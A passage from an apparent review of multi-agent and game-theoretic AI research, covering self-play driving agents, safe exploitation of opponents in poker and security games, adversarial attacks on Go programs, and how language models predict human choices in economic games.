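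Without further training, the agent beat the best earlier systems on three standard benchmarks, even though developers had built or trained each of those systems for just one benchmark. In nuPlan, which starts from recorded traffic situations, it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. The researchers attribute all of them to faulty starting positions, sensor noise or other road users. In Waymax, which also starts from recordings, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and they judged that it could have avoided only five. In CARLA, it scored between 92 and 99 out of 100 on three sets of routes, according to the tables in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026).

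No human drivers took part in these tests. In nuPlan and Waymax, the other cars start where real cars were, but a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model controls their speed. It accelerates a car towards a target speed unless the car in front is too close. The other cars in CARLA follow programmed rules. In a separate simulation, the agent drove an average of 3 million km between incidents, but it shared the road only with copies of itself, all set to put safety first.

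A high score on nuPlan may be weak evidence that a planner can deal with other drivers. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* that a rule-based planner that follows its lane and checks for collisions scores 92 out of 100 there. They built 1,000 harder scenarios, with merges, blocked lanes and dense traffic, and tested several planners in different kinds of traffic. Their self-trained driver, which had a simple reward, scored 59 in traffic of its own kind, 45 in traffic that followed a formula and 37 among replays of recorded human drivers.

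Replayed cars are harder to drive among because they cannot brake or swerve to avoid anyone. The rule-based planner's score also fell, from 29 in self-trained traffic to 21 among the replays. But a planner trained to imitate people went from 34 to 38, so the self-trained driver's drop probably also reflects a wrong model of other drivers. More training did not fix this, as the self-trained driver's collision rate in formula traffic showed no steady improvement over 100 billion steps. It stayed about ten times higher than in self-trained traffic, where it was near zero.

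### Why driving may be easier than Diplomacy

A driver can see what other drivers are doing and correct a wrong guess within a fraction of a second. If another car fails to give way, braking usually causes only a short delay. In Diplomacy, an attack fails if the ally's support does not match it, and the player cannot correct the order until the next turn. A driver can also stay safe without much help, while a Diplomacy player has trouble making progress alone.

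Gigaflow's training also prepares the agent for uncooperative drivers. Each simulated driver gets its own random reward weights, which the others cannot see, for behaviors such as avoiding collisions, staying in lane and stopping at red lights. Some drivers are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. Up to 5% of drivers occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. As with Fictitious Co-Play in Overcooked, the agent cannot rely on its partners behaving as it would. Distelzweig and colleagues, whose own driver trained with more uniform partners, consider random rewards an effective but resource-intensive way to narrow the gap.

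The designers also set some of the most arbitrary conventions in advance. The map gives each lane a direction, and Gigaflow's reward encourages agents to follow it. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues point out in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) that an agent rewarded only for reaching its destination safely might learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. Gigaflow uses no human recordings, but its lane directions and rewards still contain human knowledge.

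Self-play is less reliable for learning conventions that the reward leaves out. Sisask and colleagues tried to reproduce Gigaflow's approach on a map of Tartu, in Estonia, using randomised rewards and a network about a tenth of the size. The agent had no explicit reward for giving way at stop lines, which in Tartu mostly mean "yield". In 63 tests, two copies of the agent approached a junction, one on the main road and one behind a stop line on a side road. They never collided, but the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time. Hiding the stop lines changed who gave way in only one test.

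These agents had learned to avoid one another without learning who has priority. A person on the main road would normally expect the other car to wait, so an agent that pulls out because its copies usually let it in could cause a crash. The agent also stopped for only 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crosswalk. Its CARLA scores on the three sets of routes were 29, 17 and 23, far below Gigaflow's. The smaller network and shorter training may explain part of the difference, but Sisask and colleagues also blame missing incentives and an agent that relies too much on other drivers to cooperate.

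### A little human data

Cornelisse and colleagues applied the same idea as piKL to driving. Their reward was +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. To this they added a penalty for departing from a human model trained on as little as 10 minutes of recorded driving. They tested the agents in 10,000 new scenarios among replayed human drivers, and counted only collisions that were the agent's fault:

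| Training | Human data | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% |
| Self-play with a human model | 10 minutes | 1.4% |
| Self-play with a human model | 30 minutes | 0.7% |
| Self-play with a human model | 3 hours | 0.6% |
| Self-play with a human model | 30 hours | 0.8% |
| Imitation with further tuning | 52 days | 1.6% |

Agents trained directly with the replays caused collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of scenarios, a rough estimate of what a best response could achieve. By this measure, a wrong model adds almost two percentage points to the collision rate of the purely self-trained agent and 0.3 to 0.6 points to the rates of agents with at least 30 minutes of human data. The remaining crashes were also less severe, as the share with an impact above 15 mph fell from 23.3% to 2.0%.

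Thirty minutes of human data probably helped both by teaching the agents human conventions and by making them more patient. They took 6.4 seconds on average to complete a scenario, compared with 3.8 for the purely self-trained agents. They also kept larger gaps, cut in less and yielded more at junctions, which makes driving safer with any partner. Even among the agents' own copies, collisions fell from 1.0% to 0.2%, though the agents left the road slightly more often, in 1.4% of scenarios instead of 0.6%.

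Researchers disagree about how much human data should guide self-play. *SPACeR* (2025) guides its agents with a large model of human driving, because agents trained only to maximise reward may behave unpredictably around people. *TerraZero* (2026) objects that such methods stop the agent from exploring beyond recorded behaviour. The results of Cornelisse and colleagues partly counter this objection, since their agents drove much better than the human models that guided them.

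All of these collision rates come from simulation. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that driving skills learned by self-play can carry over to real-world camera images, but handling drivers who react is a different problem. Replayed cars are poor substitutes for such drivers because they don't respond to the agent. In the 200 most difficult scenarios that Cornelisse and colleagues selected, their agents' at-fault collision rate rose to 2.1–2.8%, partly because some replayed cars cut in so abruptly that the agent could hardly have avoided them. A human driver might have seen the agent and waited, or might have misread its intentions and caused a crash that would not appear in a replay.

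## Exploiting mistakes or playing safe in competitive games

An agent needs a decent model of humans just to avoid bad results in Diplomacy and in traffic, but not in a two-player zero-sum game, where an equilibrium strategy earns at least the value of the game against any opponent. An agent can earn more by acting on a model of its opponent, but it then gives up part of that guarantee.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores -1 and a draw scores 0. The equilibrium strategy chooses each throw with probability 1/3 and averages 0 whatever the opponent does. If the opponent throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an agent that always throws paper wins half of the rounds and loses a quarter, so it gains an average of 0.25 a round. But it would lose 1 a round if the opponent switched to always throwing scissors.

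The agent can limit this risk with a budget, the most it is willing to lose per round on average against the worst possible opponent. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, introduced the idea because many programs that model their opponents could do arbitrarily badly against one they failed to model. With a budget of 0.1, the obvious plan is to throw paper on purpose in a tenth of the rounds and play the equilibrium strategy in the rest. That gains 0.025 a round, but another strategy gains twice as much at the same risk:

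| Strategy | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Gain | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |
| Equilibrium, with paper in a tenth of rounds | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.025 | −0.1 |
| Best within a budget of 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.433 | 0.233 | 0.05 | −0.1 |
| Best within a budget of 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.167 | −0.333 |
| Always paper | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −1 |

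To make room for more paper, the simple mixture reduces rock and scissors equally. The better strategy reduces only scissors, the worst throw against this opponent. It loses 0.1 a round to someone who always throws paper, as well as to someone who always throws scissors. The weakness against paper uses no more of the budget, because the budget limits only the worst-case loss.

A larger budget brings diminishing returns. Up to a budget of 1/3, each unit of risk adds half a unit of gain. At that point the agent has stopped throwing scissors, so any further increase in paper has to replace rock, and each unit of risk adds only an eighth of a unit. The first third of the risk therefore brings two-thirds of the possible gain. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) uses matching pennies, a similar game with two choices, to show that an agent can miss less of the available gain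 only by taking more risk.

### Poker programs built to beat one opponent

Poker rewards exploitation more than most games, since a player wants to win as much money as possible and weak players can lose a lot. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, tested how well a best response to one poker program does against others. They used two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which bet sizes are fixed, and measured winnings in millibets, or thousandths of a small bet. A player who folds every hand loses 750 millibets per hand.

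The researchers built responses to seven programs. They typically watched each program play 5 million hands against a simple player that called and raised at random. They counted how often the program took each action in each kind of situation, then used these counts to compute a best response in a simplified version of the game that treats similar hands as the same.

One of the seven programs, A60, was a failed experiment from an earlier project. The response built to beat A60 won 2,170 millibets a hand from it, nearly three times as much as it would have won from someone who always folded. But it lost to every other program, by between 305 and 701 millibets a hand. A near-equilibrium player won only 93 millibets a hand from A60 but lost to none of the programs. The best responses to the other six programs all lost to A60, even though A60 was weak.

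Even a slightly wrong model of the opponent reduced winnings considerably. Two of the programs were computed by the same method and differed only in how long it had run. The response to one won 75 millibets a hand against the other, about 30% less than the 106 won by the response to the actual opponent.

### Restricted Nash response

Johanson and colleagues wanted a strategy that would profit if the model was roughly right without losing heavily if it was wrong. Their solution, the restricted Nash response, treats the model as partly reliable. The agent imagines an opponent who follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays freely against the agent. It then computes an equilibrium of this modified game, which amounts to choosing the strategy x that maximizes

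p × u(x, model) + (1 − p) × min over y of u(x, y).

The first term rewards the agent for exploiting the model, and the second penalizes it for being exploitable. At p = 0 the agent plays an equilibrium strategy, and at p = 1 it plays a best response to the model.

In the rock-paper-scissors example, the agent plays the equilibrium strategy when p is below 2/3. Between 2/3 and 8/9, it throws rock a third of the time and paper two-thirds of the time, and above 8/9 it always throws paper. The strategy changes in jumps because the trade-off between risk and gain has only two rates, a half and an eighth. Poker has so many situations that the rate changes almost smoothly, so each p gives a slightly different strategy.

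Johanson and colleagues proved that no other strategy earns more against the model than these strategies do without also being more exploitable. Computing one of them took less than a day on an ordinary processor, whereas searching directly for the best strategy within a given limit on exploitability was not feasible for poker.

In poker, as in rock-paper-scissors, the trade-off curve is steep at first and then flattens, so the agent can give up a little profit and become far less exploitable. The researchers chose p for each program so that the worst-case loss in the simplified game was about 100 millibets a hand. The results for A60, in millibets a hand, were:

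| Strategy | Against A60 | Against the other seven programs | Average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −701 to −305 | −142 |
| Restricted response to A60 | 582 | −45 to 63 | 78 |
| Near-equilibrium player | 93 | 0 to 123 | 56 |

The near-equilibrium player is one of the eight, so its lowest result, 0, comes from playing a copy of itself. The restricted response has the highest average, but only because of A60. Three of the seven restricted responses averaged less than the near-equilibrium player. Hedging therefore does not guarantee a gain from modelling, and it helps most when some opponents are very weak.

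A program can also store several responses and learn during a match which one works. Johanson and colleagues gave one program four restricted responses and another the four corresponding best responses, then tested both in 1,000-hand matches against two competition programs that the researchers had not modelled. The program with restricted responses won more than the near-equilibrium player, while the one with best responses did poorly.

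### Models built from too little data

A person playing 100 hands an hour would need 10,000 hours to produce a million recorded games. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling (2009) found that restricted Nash responses perform poorly with much less data. They tested against an overly aggressive program that even a perfect response could beat by only 28 millibets a game. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising p made the agent both more exploitable and less profitable.

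The method also depended on whom the opponent had played in the recorded games. It worked when the opponent had faced a player that never folded, because those games covered many different situations. Recordings of the opponent playing a copy of itself were useless, since many situations never came up. For those situations, the model assumed without evidence that the opponent would call, and the response was built to exploit that assumption.

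Data biased response replaces the single p with a separate one for each decision point. In one version, the probability that the imagined opponent follows the model rises linearly from zero with no observations to a chosen maximum at ten. Where the agent has never seen the opponent act, it prepares for a perfect player. With only 100 or 1,000 observed games, this agent gained very little, but it also became only slightly more exploitable. It could even gain from the self-play recordings, although less than from the other recordings.

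More data does not help if the model has the wrong form. A common method starts with a limited set of candidate strategies and updates the probability of each as the opponent plays. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, gives an example in which the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors equally often, but none of the three candidates matches that strategy. After enough rounds, the method assigns nearly all the probability to a candidate that plays rock 20% of the time and the other two 40% each. The best response to that candidate is to always play scissors, for an expected gain of 0.2 a round. Against the real opponent, this gains nothing on average, and the agent could lose 1 a round if the opponent notices and switches to rock.

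### Opponents who feign weakness

So far the opponent's weakness has been fixed, but a clever opponent can play badly on purpose, wait for the agent to respond and then punish the response. In rock-paper-scissors, a deceiver who favours rock loses 0.25 a round against an agent that always throws paper. A single round of scissors then recovers the losses from four rounds of pretence. Against the agent with a budget of 0.1, the deceiver loses 0.05 a round and later wins 0.1, so each round of punishment makes up for only two rounds of pretence. The budget makes deception less profitable, but the agent can still lose overall if it is slow to notice the change.

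In 2011, Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm conjectured that no agent could exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game. They disproved the conjecture four years later, as Jeary and Turrini (2023) recount in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*. An agent can exploit an opponent safely by risking only what it has already gained from the opponent's mistakes.

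Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move that loses to the other three. No sensible player would use it, so the equilibrium stays the same. If the opponent uses it anyway, an agent playing the equilibrium wins 1 for certain, which is 1 more than the value of the game. The agent records this as credit. In the next round it can safely commit to paper, because if the opponent throws scissors, the agent loses only the credit. If the opponent throws rock, the credit grows to 2.

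Ganzfried and Sandholm call such mistakes gifts. An opponent's strategy is a gift if it does worse than a best response against one of the agent's equilibrium strategies. In every round, the agent chooses a strategy whose exploitability is no higher than its current credit. It then adds to that credit what it earned in expectation above the value of the game, or subtracts any shortfall. In poker, the agent cannot see how the opponent would have played other cards, so it assumes the opponent would have played them perfectly, which keeps it from counting gifts it never received.

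Jeary and Turrini adapted the method for agents that know only an approximate equilibrium. Such an agent can't promise the value of the game, so it promises to do no worse than the worst case of the strategy it started with. They tested it in a small poker game with four possible bet sizes, in matches of 1,000 hands. The agent always sat in the first seat, which is at a disadvantage, so a small average loss is normal there. The average winnings per hand were:

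| Opponent | Equilibrium play | Risking only gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Plays at random throughout | 0.239 | 0.583 |
| Stays close to equilibrium but errs somewhat | −0.027 | −0.010 |
| Plays at random for 100 hands, then best-responds | −0.018 | 0.002 |
| Plays near the equilibrium | −0.056 | −0.056 |

The third opponent is a deceiver that responds perfectly to whatever strategy the agent uses for the last 900 hands. The agent still did slightly better than it would have by playing the equilibrium strategy throughout, because it risked only what it had gained from the deceiver in the first 100 hands and went back to playing safe once those gains were gone.

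The method can't exploit mistakes in ordinary rock-paper-scissors. Every throw averages exactly 0 against the equilibrium strategy, so someone who favours rock never gives a gift and the agent never builds up any credit. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) shows that the agent can start exploiting such an opponent by risking a small fixed stake. It risks losing at most a constant amount in total, however many rounds it plays, and its winnings against an opponent with a fixed weakness grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

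The agent begins with a strategy that is almost entirely the equilibrium, plus a small share chosen by a learning algorithm. Whenever the equilibrium strategy appears to be falling well behind what another strategy would have earned, the agent restarts the algorithm and doubles its share. An opponent can therefore do serious damage only after losing to the agent for some time. Learning also reduces the agent's winnings by an amount that grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so the agent is certain to profit only in long matches. If the equilibrium strategy never uses some actions, the agent can't use them either, and it misses any weakness that it could exploit only with those actions.

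### Checking the worst case before playing

These methods derive their safety from the way they construct a strategy. In July 2026, Li and Huang, in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, published a method that checks the finished strategy instead. During a match, the agent repeats four steps:

1. It counts the opponent's actions in groups of similar situations, and looks for actions whose frequency is clearly different from the equilibrium frequency, allowing for chance.
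2. It builds a cautious model of the opponent that includes only these differences, each at the smallest size that the data allow.
3. It computes restricted responses to the model for several values of p.
4. It works out exactly how much each candidate would lose to a perfect opponent, and plays only a candidate whose worst case is within the budget.

The last step does not use the opponent model. If the model is wrong, the agent may earn less, but its average loss cannot exceed its budget. It can still lose more than that in a single match because of bad cards.

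Li and Huang first tested the method in Leduc hold'em, a very small poker game, against 24 programs with different weaknesses. Matches lasted 800 hands, with a budget of 0.15 chips a hand. By the last fifth of a match, the agent was gaining 0.209 chips a hand over equilibrium play. A best response with perfect knowledge of each opponent would have gained 1.169, but it could also have lost more than 6 a hand to a different opponent.

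They also tried an equal mix of the equilibrium strategy and a best response to the same cautious model. This gained slightly more, 0.227, but could lose up to 2.04 chips, almost 14 times the budget. The same problem appears on a smaller scale in rock-paper-scissors, where adding some rounds of pure paper uses the budget poorly.

One test opponent began with a large weakness, waited for the agent to respond to it, and then played a perfect reply to every strategy the agent used. Over the whole match, the agent lost 0.009 chips a hand, compared with 1.25 for the same system without the budget. In 36,000 hands of such tests across three small games, the agent never exceeded its budget by more than rounding error.

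Playing safe makes the agent slow to exploit mistakes. It made a profit from only 13 of the 24 opponents. If an opponent should take some action 10% of the time but takes it 28% of the time, confirming the difference takes about 1,000 observations, and an 800-hand match provides only tens for each group of situations. Among the 12 opponents whose weaknesses were many small errors, the agent found something to exploit in one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. In a slightly larger game, three opponents made a blunder worth at least 1.3 chips a hand to a best response, but the situation came up so rarely that the agent gained nothing in 800 hands.

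All of these opponents were programs, and the ones the agent profited from never changed how they played. People are likely to change their play over 5,000 hands as they get tired, learn or lose their temper. The check also requires going through the entire game tree, which takes a few thousandths of a second in Leduc hold'em, but limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁸ states. For larger games, researchers have to accept weaker guarantees. In *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, Ge et al. (2024) propose that an agent should never become more exploitable than it would have been without trying to exploit anyone.

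### Security games with human attackers

Researchers have tested these approaches against people most thoroughly in security games, which model problems such as assigning guards to airport terminals. The defender has too few guards to cover every target, so it chooses the probability of protecting each one. The attacker studies these probabilities and picks a target. The two sides may value a target differently, so the game is usually not zero-sum, and an attacker's mistake can hurt the defender.

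A made-up example with one guard and two targets shows why the choice of model matters. A successful attack on target A gains the attacker 6 and costs the defender 6. At target B it gains the attacker only 2 but costs the defender 10. An attack on a guarded target fails, with no gain or loss to either side. The noisy attacker in the table follows the logit formula with β = 1:

| Defence | Time the guard spends at A | Loss to a perfect attacker | Loss to a noisy attacker | Worst case |
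|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes a perfect attacker | 75% | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Minimizes the worst case | 37.5% | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Best response to the noisy attacker | 55% | 2.7 | 3.17 | 5.5 |
| Limits the damage from each mistake | 50% | 3 | 3.24 | 5 |

The first defence guards A as much as possible while keeping it at least as attractive as B, and relies on the attacker choosing A. A person who sees two equally good targets may well choose B, and the defender then loses five times as much. The worst-case defence avoids that danger but guards B so heavily that A becomes an easy target.

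The last row follows the idea behind MATCH, a method that does not try to predict the attacker. When the attacker makes a mistake, MATCH limits the defender's extra loss to a fixed multiple of what the attacker loses, and here that multiple is 1. The resulting defence does almost as well as the best response to the noisy attacker, and it doesn't require an estimate of β. If β were 0.25, MATCH would lose 3.76 on average, compared with 3.82 for the defence built for β = 1.

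Early experiments favoured MATCH. In one set, 363 people played 8,823 games as attackers, and MATCH did at least as well as a quantal-response defence in most settings. Nguyen et al. (2013) then improved the human model in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*. Their attacker still chooses noisily, but judges a target by a weighted sum of how well guarded it is, the reward for success and the penalty for failure, instead of by its expected payoff. In experiments with 547 people and 11,102 games, the defence based on this model significantly outperformed both MATCH and improved versions of it.

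The experiments therefore support exploiting human mistakes, provided the model describes how people actually choose. A model that only added noise to a correct calculation of expected payoffs did not beat a method with no human model. Nguyen et al. also tested security experts, who played more rationally than the online workers. Against them, the new defence still did better than one that assumes perfect rationality, but its lead over MATCH was smaller, so there is less to gain from modelling the mistakes of better attackers.

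An unusual attacker can still exploit a defence fitted to typical people. In the example, an attacker who wanted to harm the defender as much as possible would choose B, and the defender would lose 5.5. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) measures the same weakness in randomly generated zero-sum games. Strategies designed only for a noisy opponent were highly exploitable, and a version that also prepared for a perfect opponent was much less so.

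Safe exploitation has also worked against people in a physical game. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* describes a table-tennis robot that had to choose a forehand, backhand or middle position before a person served. It learned each player's preferences while keeping its expected result above the worst-case guarantee with high probability, which helped it return more serves. But a program can beat people without exploiting them. Libratus defeated top professionals at two-player no-limit poker in 2017 by staying as close to equilibrium as it could.

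### How safe are superhuman agents?

An agent that is too complex to check may be much further from equilibrium than its results suggest. DORA beat top human players at two-player Diplomacy, but a program that Bakhtin and colleagues trained to exploit it won 90.5% of the time.

Finding a weakness in a strategy can take far more games than any person will ever play. Davis (2015), in a thesis on poker programs, cites extensive evidence that a strategy's exploitability can be a poor predictor of how well it does against actual opponents. A designer who expects ordinary human opponents may reasonably accept a weakness that only a machine could find. But failing to train a program that exploits the strategy is weak evidence that the strategy has no weakness, since a better exploiter might still exist.

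People may be able to exploit a weakness that only a machine can find. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an exploiter for KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and reported in 2023 that it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The exploiter wins with a trick rather than by playing Go well. It lets KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the exploiter's groups, then surrounds the ring and captures it because KataGo responds too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. The trick also works on other superhuman Go programs.

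Self-play had rarely, if ever, produced such positions, because no copy of KataGo would play that way. An obvious remedy is to add them to its training. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, training against a series of new exploiters, and replacing the type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained exploiters beat all three, mostly with new variations on the ring. Fixing one weakness at a time had not made the programs safe, even in a game with fixed rules and a clear winner.

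### More than two players

With three or more players, even a perfectly computed equilibrium strategy loses its guarantee. An agent could prepare for all the others to join forces against it, but it would then play far too cautiously if each is actually pursuing its own interests. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) proposes a compromise in which the agent assumes that each opponent plays rationally with a given probability and could do anything the rest of the time. If the agent has a model of an opponent, it can use that instead of assuming the worst case, which extends the restricted Nash response to games with several players.

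Two-player games that are not zero-sum need a similar compromise. In *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, Damer and Gini let the designer separately set how much confidence to place in a prediction of the other player and how far the agent's worst-case result may fall below the best it could guarantee. That guarantee can be worth very little in a game where both players could gain by cooperating, because it allows for a player who would accept a loss just to hurt the agent.

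## What language models expect of human players

A self-trained game agent may never see a human move before it plays against a person. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict text that people wrote. That text includes game theory textbooks, reports of experiments and many accounts of people bargaining, bluffing and making mistakes. Developers then train the model further, for instance by rewarding correct answers to hard problems or good results in play against other models.

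A language model has plenty of information about how people behave but may still misjudge them. It might expect ordinary players to know the textbook solution, or it might be able to describe how people play but not use that information when choosing its own move.

### Guessing games against described opponents

In the guessing game, each player picks a number, and the one closest to a set fraction of the group's average wins. A player's guess therefore suggests what they expect from the others. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) presented 16 published versions of the game to five models from 2024 and 2025 and told them who their opponents were. Each model answered every version 50 times. No people took part, but the averages from the original experiments show what a model should have guessed.

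The table covers the four versions that had about 18 players and a published human average. The target is the required fraction of that average. Including a model's own guess in the average would have lowered the target by at most 1.3 points.

| Opponents | Human average | Target | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagel's students, two-thirds of the average | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
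| Nagel's students, half of the average | 27.1 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| First-year economics students, two-thirds | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Game theory conference audiences, two-thirds | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

In 18 of the 20 cases, the model guessed lower than people did, and Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that the models play with more sophistication. But matching the average human guess would not win the game. Nine of the models' 20 guesses were above the target and 11 were below it, so the models did not consistently overestimate how well people would play.

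All five models guessed too low against Nagel's students in the two-thirds game. The two GPT models guessed 22, which would have had a fair chance of winning, although many students guessed close to that number too. Claude's 16 and Gemini's 15 would probably have lost to one of those students, and Llama's 3 almost certainly would have. Over all four versions, Claude missed the target by an average of 3.2 points, the GPT and Gemini models by 5 to 6, and Llama by 12.2. A player who guessed the human average each time would have missed by 10.5.

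*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) summarises this study's result as a guess of around 18 for models, compared with 37 for humans. The study's final version reports no such combined figure, and one number for all the models would hide the difference between a guess of 22, which might have won, and a guess of 3.

The models also adjusted to the description of their opponents. Two versions of the prompt described opponents with either high or low scores on a test of whether people stop to check an intuitive answer. In the two-thirds game, Gemini guessed 24.9 on average against the low scorers and 0.4 against the high scorers. A guess of 24.9 is right if the group averages about 37, as Nagel's students did, but 0.4 is right only if the group averages 0.6, and even the game theory audiences averaged 19. Gemini apparently assumed that high scorers reason all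 the way to the equilibrium. Llama's guess of 0.5 suggests the same assumption, while Claude and GPT-4o guessed between 8 and 9.

The instructions may have encouraged this by describing each model as equal to its opponents in skill, knowledge and intelligence. Rewriting the instructions with synonyms also raised GPT-4o mini's average guess against Nagel's students from 22 to 34 and lowered Gemini's from 15 to 7.

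A model can guess poorly even when it has a reasonable idea of how people think. With only two players, 0 is the best choice whatever the opponent does, but none of the models' answers gave that argument. In one answer, GPT-4o mini reasoned that a first-year student would probably choose about 50, then worked down to 33 and finally to 22, which it guessed. This was a reasonable account of how students think, but it left out the fact that the lower number always wins.

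### Newer models and less familiar games

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 language models with people who had played economic games on a platform called MobLab. For the first round of the two-thirds game, it calculated how far a model's guesses would have to move, on average, to match the distribution of human guesses. The distance was about 19 points for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and about 35 for the two versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Terra.

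If a model always guessed 0, its distance from the average human guess would equal that average. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra had the same distance, 35.5, which suggests that both nearly always guessed 0. If so, the average human guess was about 35.5 and the target about 24, so both models would have lost by greatly overestimating how well people reason.

In another test, the models saw the results of earlier rounds and tried to win the next one against recorded players. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did best, each winning 17% of contests. Claude Opus 5 won 16%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 12% and GPT-5.6 Sol 10%. The benchmark does not include group sizes, so it is hard to tell whether 17% is good. An average player would win about 6% of contests in a group of 18 and about 33% in a group of three.

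GPT-4.1, released in April 2025 without the training in step-by-step reasoning that later GPT models received, won more often than GPT-5.4 or either version of GPT-5.6. Better reasoning evidently does not guarantee better guesses about people, but the two are compatible, since recent Claude models did about as well as GPT-4.1.

Some models instead reason too few steps ahead. In *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, models playing the guessing game reasoned zero to one step ahead, less than people had in earlier experiments. In the 11–20 money request game, the most advanced of the early-2024 models that Gao and colleagues tested also stopped reasoning too soon, requesting 19 or 20 instead of the more profitable 17.

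The models' answers in that game also did not shift the way people's did. In the cycle version, where students shifted towards 19, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus answered as they had in the basic game. GPT-3.5 moved towards 12, which hardly anyone would choose. GPT-4 reasoned less deeply when the instructions were in Chinese than when they were in English.

Gao and colleagues suspect that memory explains why models look so capable in the guessing game and so limited in the 11–20 game. When asked, the models perfectly recited the instructions of classic games that test the same kind of reasoning, but they could not recite those of the 11–20 game. Teo proposes more broadly that a model retrieves the published solution to a famous game and so bypasses the limits on calculation that shape human play.

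This would explain a guess of 0, but not GPT-4o's guess of 22 or its lower guesses against cleverer opponents. Alekseenko and colleagues also disguised the guessing game as a television contest in which players put stones into a pot. Against Nagel's students in the two-thirds game, the average guesses of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o changed by less than 1.5 points. The disguise should have changed them more if the models had only been recalling a familiar puzzle. But the models may have recognised the game anyway, and they probably remember the results of human experiments as well as the textbook solution.

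### Adjusting from round to round

People who play a game repeatedly learn from what the others do. Teo tested whether language models do the same in a public goods game. Four players each receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 to each player, so contributing a token costs its owner 0.6 but earns the group 1.6. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends the round with 32 tokens instead of 20, though any one player would earn more by keeping their tokens. In experiments, people typically start by contributing about half their tokens and give less as the rounds go on.

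The study used Qwen 2.5, a family of freely available models, in 360 settings. The settings varied in model size, randomness, numerical precision, wording, and whether the model had been trained to follow instructions. There were three wordings and six model sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In the human data, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' contributions rose at every size, by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round.

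Teo also told the models directly how much the other players were giving on average. For each extra token in that average, the largest model raised its own contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens, depending on the level of randomness. This is close to the 0.5 to 0.7 typical of people who match others' contributions. Teo concludes that the model can respond sensibly to others but, instead of revising its expectations during a game, uses a fixed level of reasoning that it associates with that type of game.

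The rising contributions are weak evidence for this, because each model played only with copies of itself. If the copies start alike and none cuts back, none gives the others a reason to. The experiment doesn't show what the models would do with people whose contributions were falling. Telling the models which round was the last was a better test of whether they think ahead, because by then there is no future cooperation to protect. The largest model kept contributing as before at four of the five levels of randomness. More capable models may behave differently. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark of 25 models, which found that more capable models stopped cooperating in the last round.

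Teo reports that larger Qwen models reason more deeply in the guessing game, but two of the six sizes do not follow this pattern. The largest model guessed 44.4 at every level of randomness, far above the 24.5 that would have won among Nagel's students.

Other models do adjust. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* found that the models' guesses moved towards the equilibrium over repeated rounds, much as people's do. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) had four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1, play 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 simple programs, and compared their results with those of 411 people who had played the same programs. The leading models learned an opponent's habits better than the people did.

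A win earned 3 points, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Some of the programs followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever would have beaten the opponent's last move. A player who worked out the rule could average at least 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 = 2.6 points a round, while the equilibrium strategy of choosing at random averages only 0.67. The leading models won more often than people and could beat more complicated opponents.

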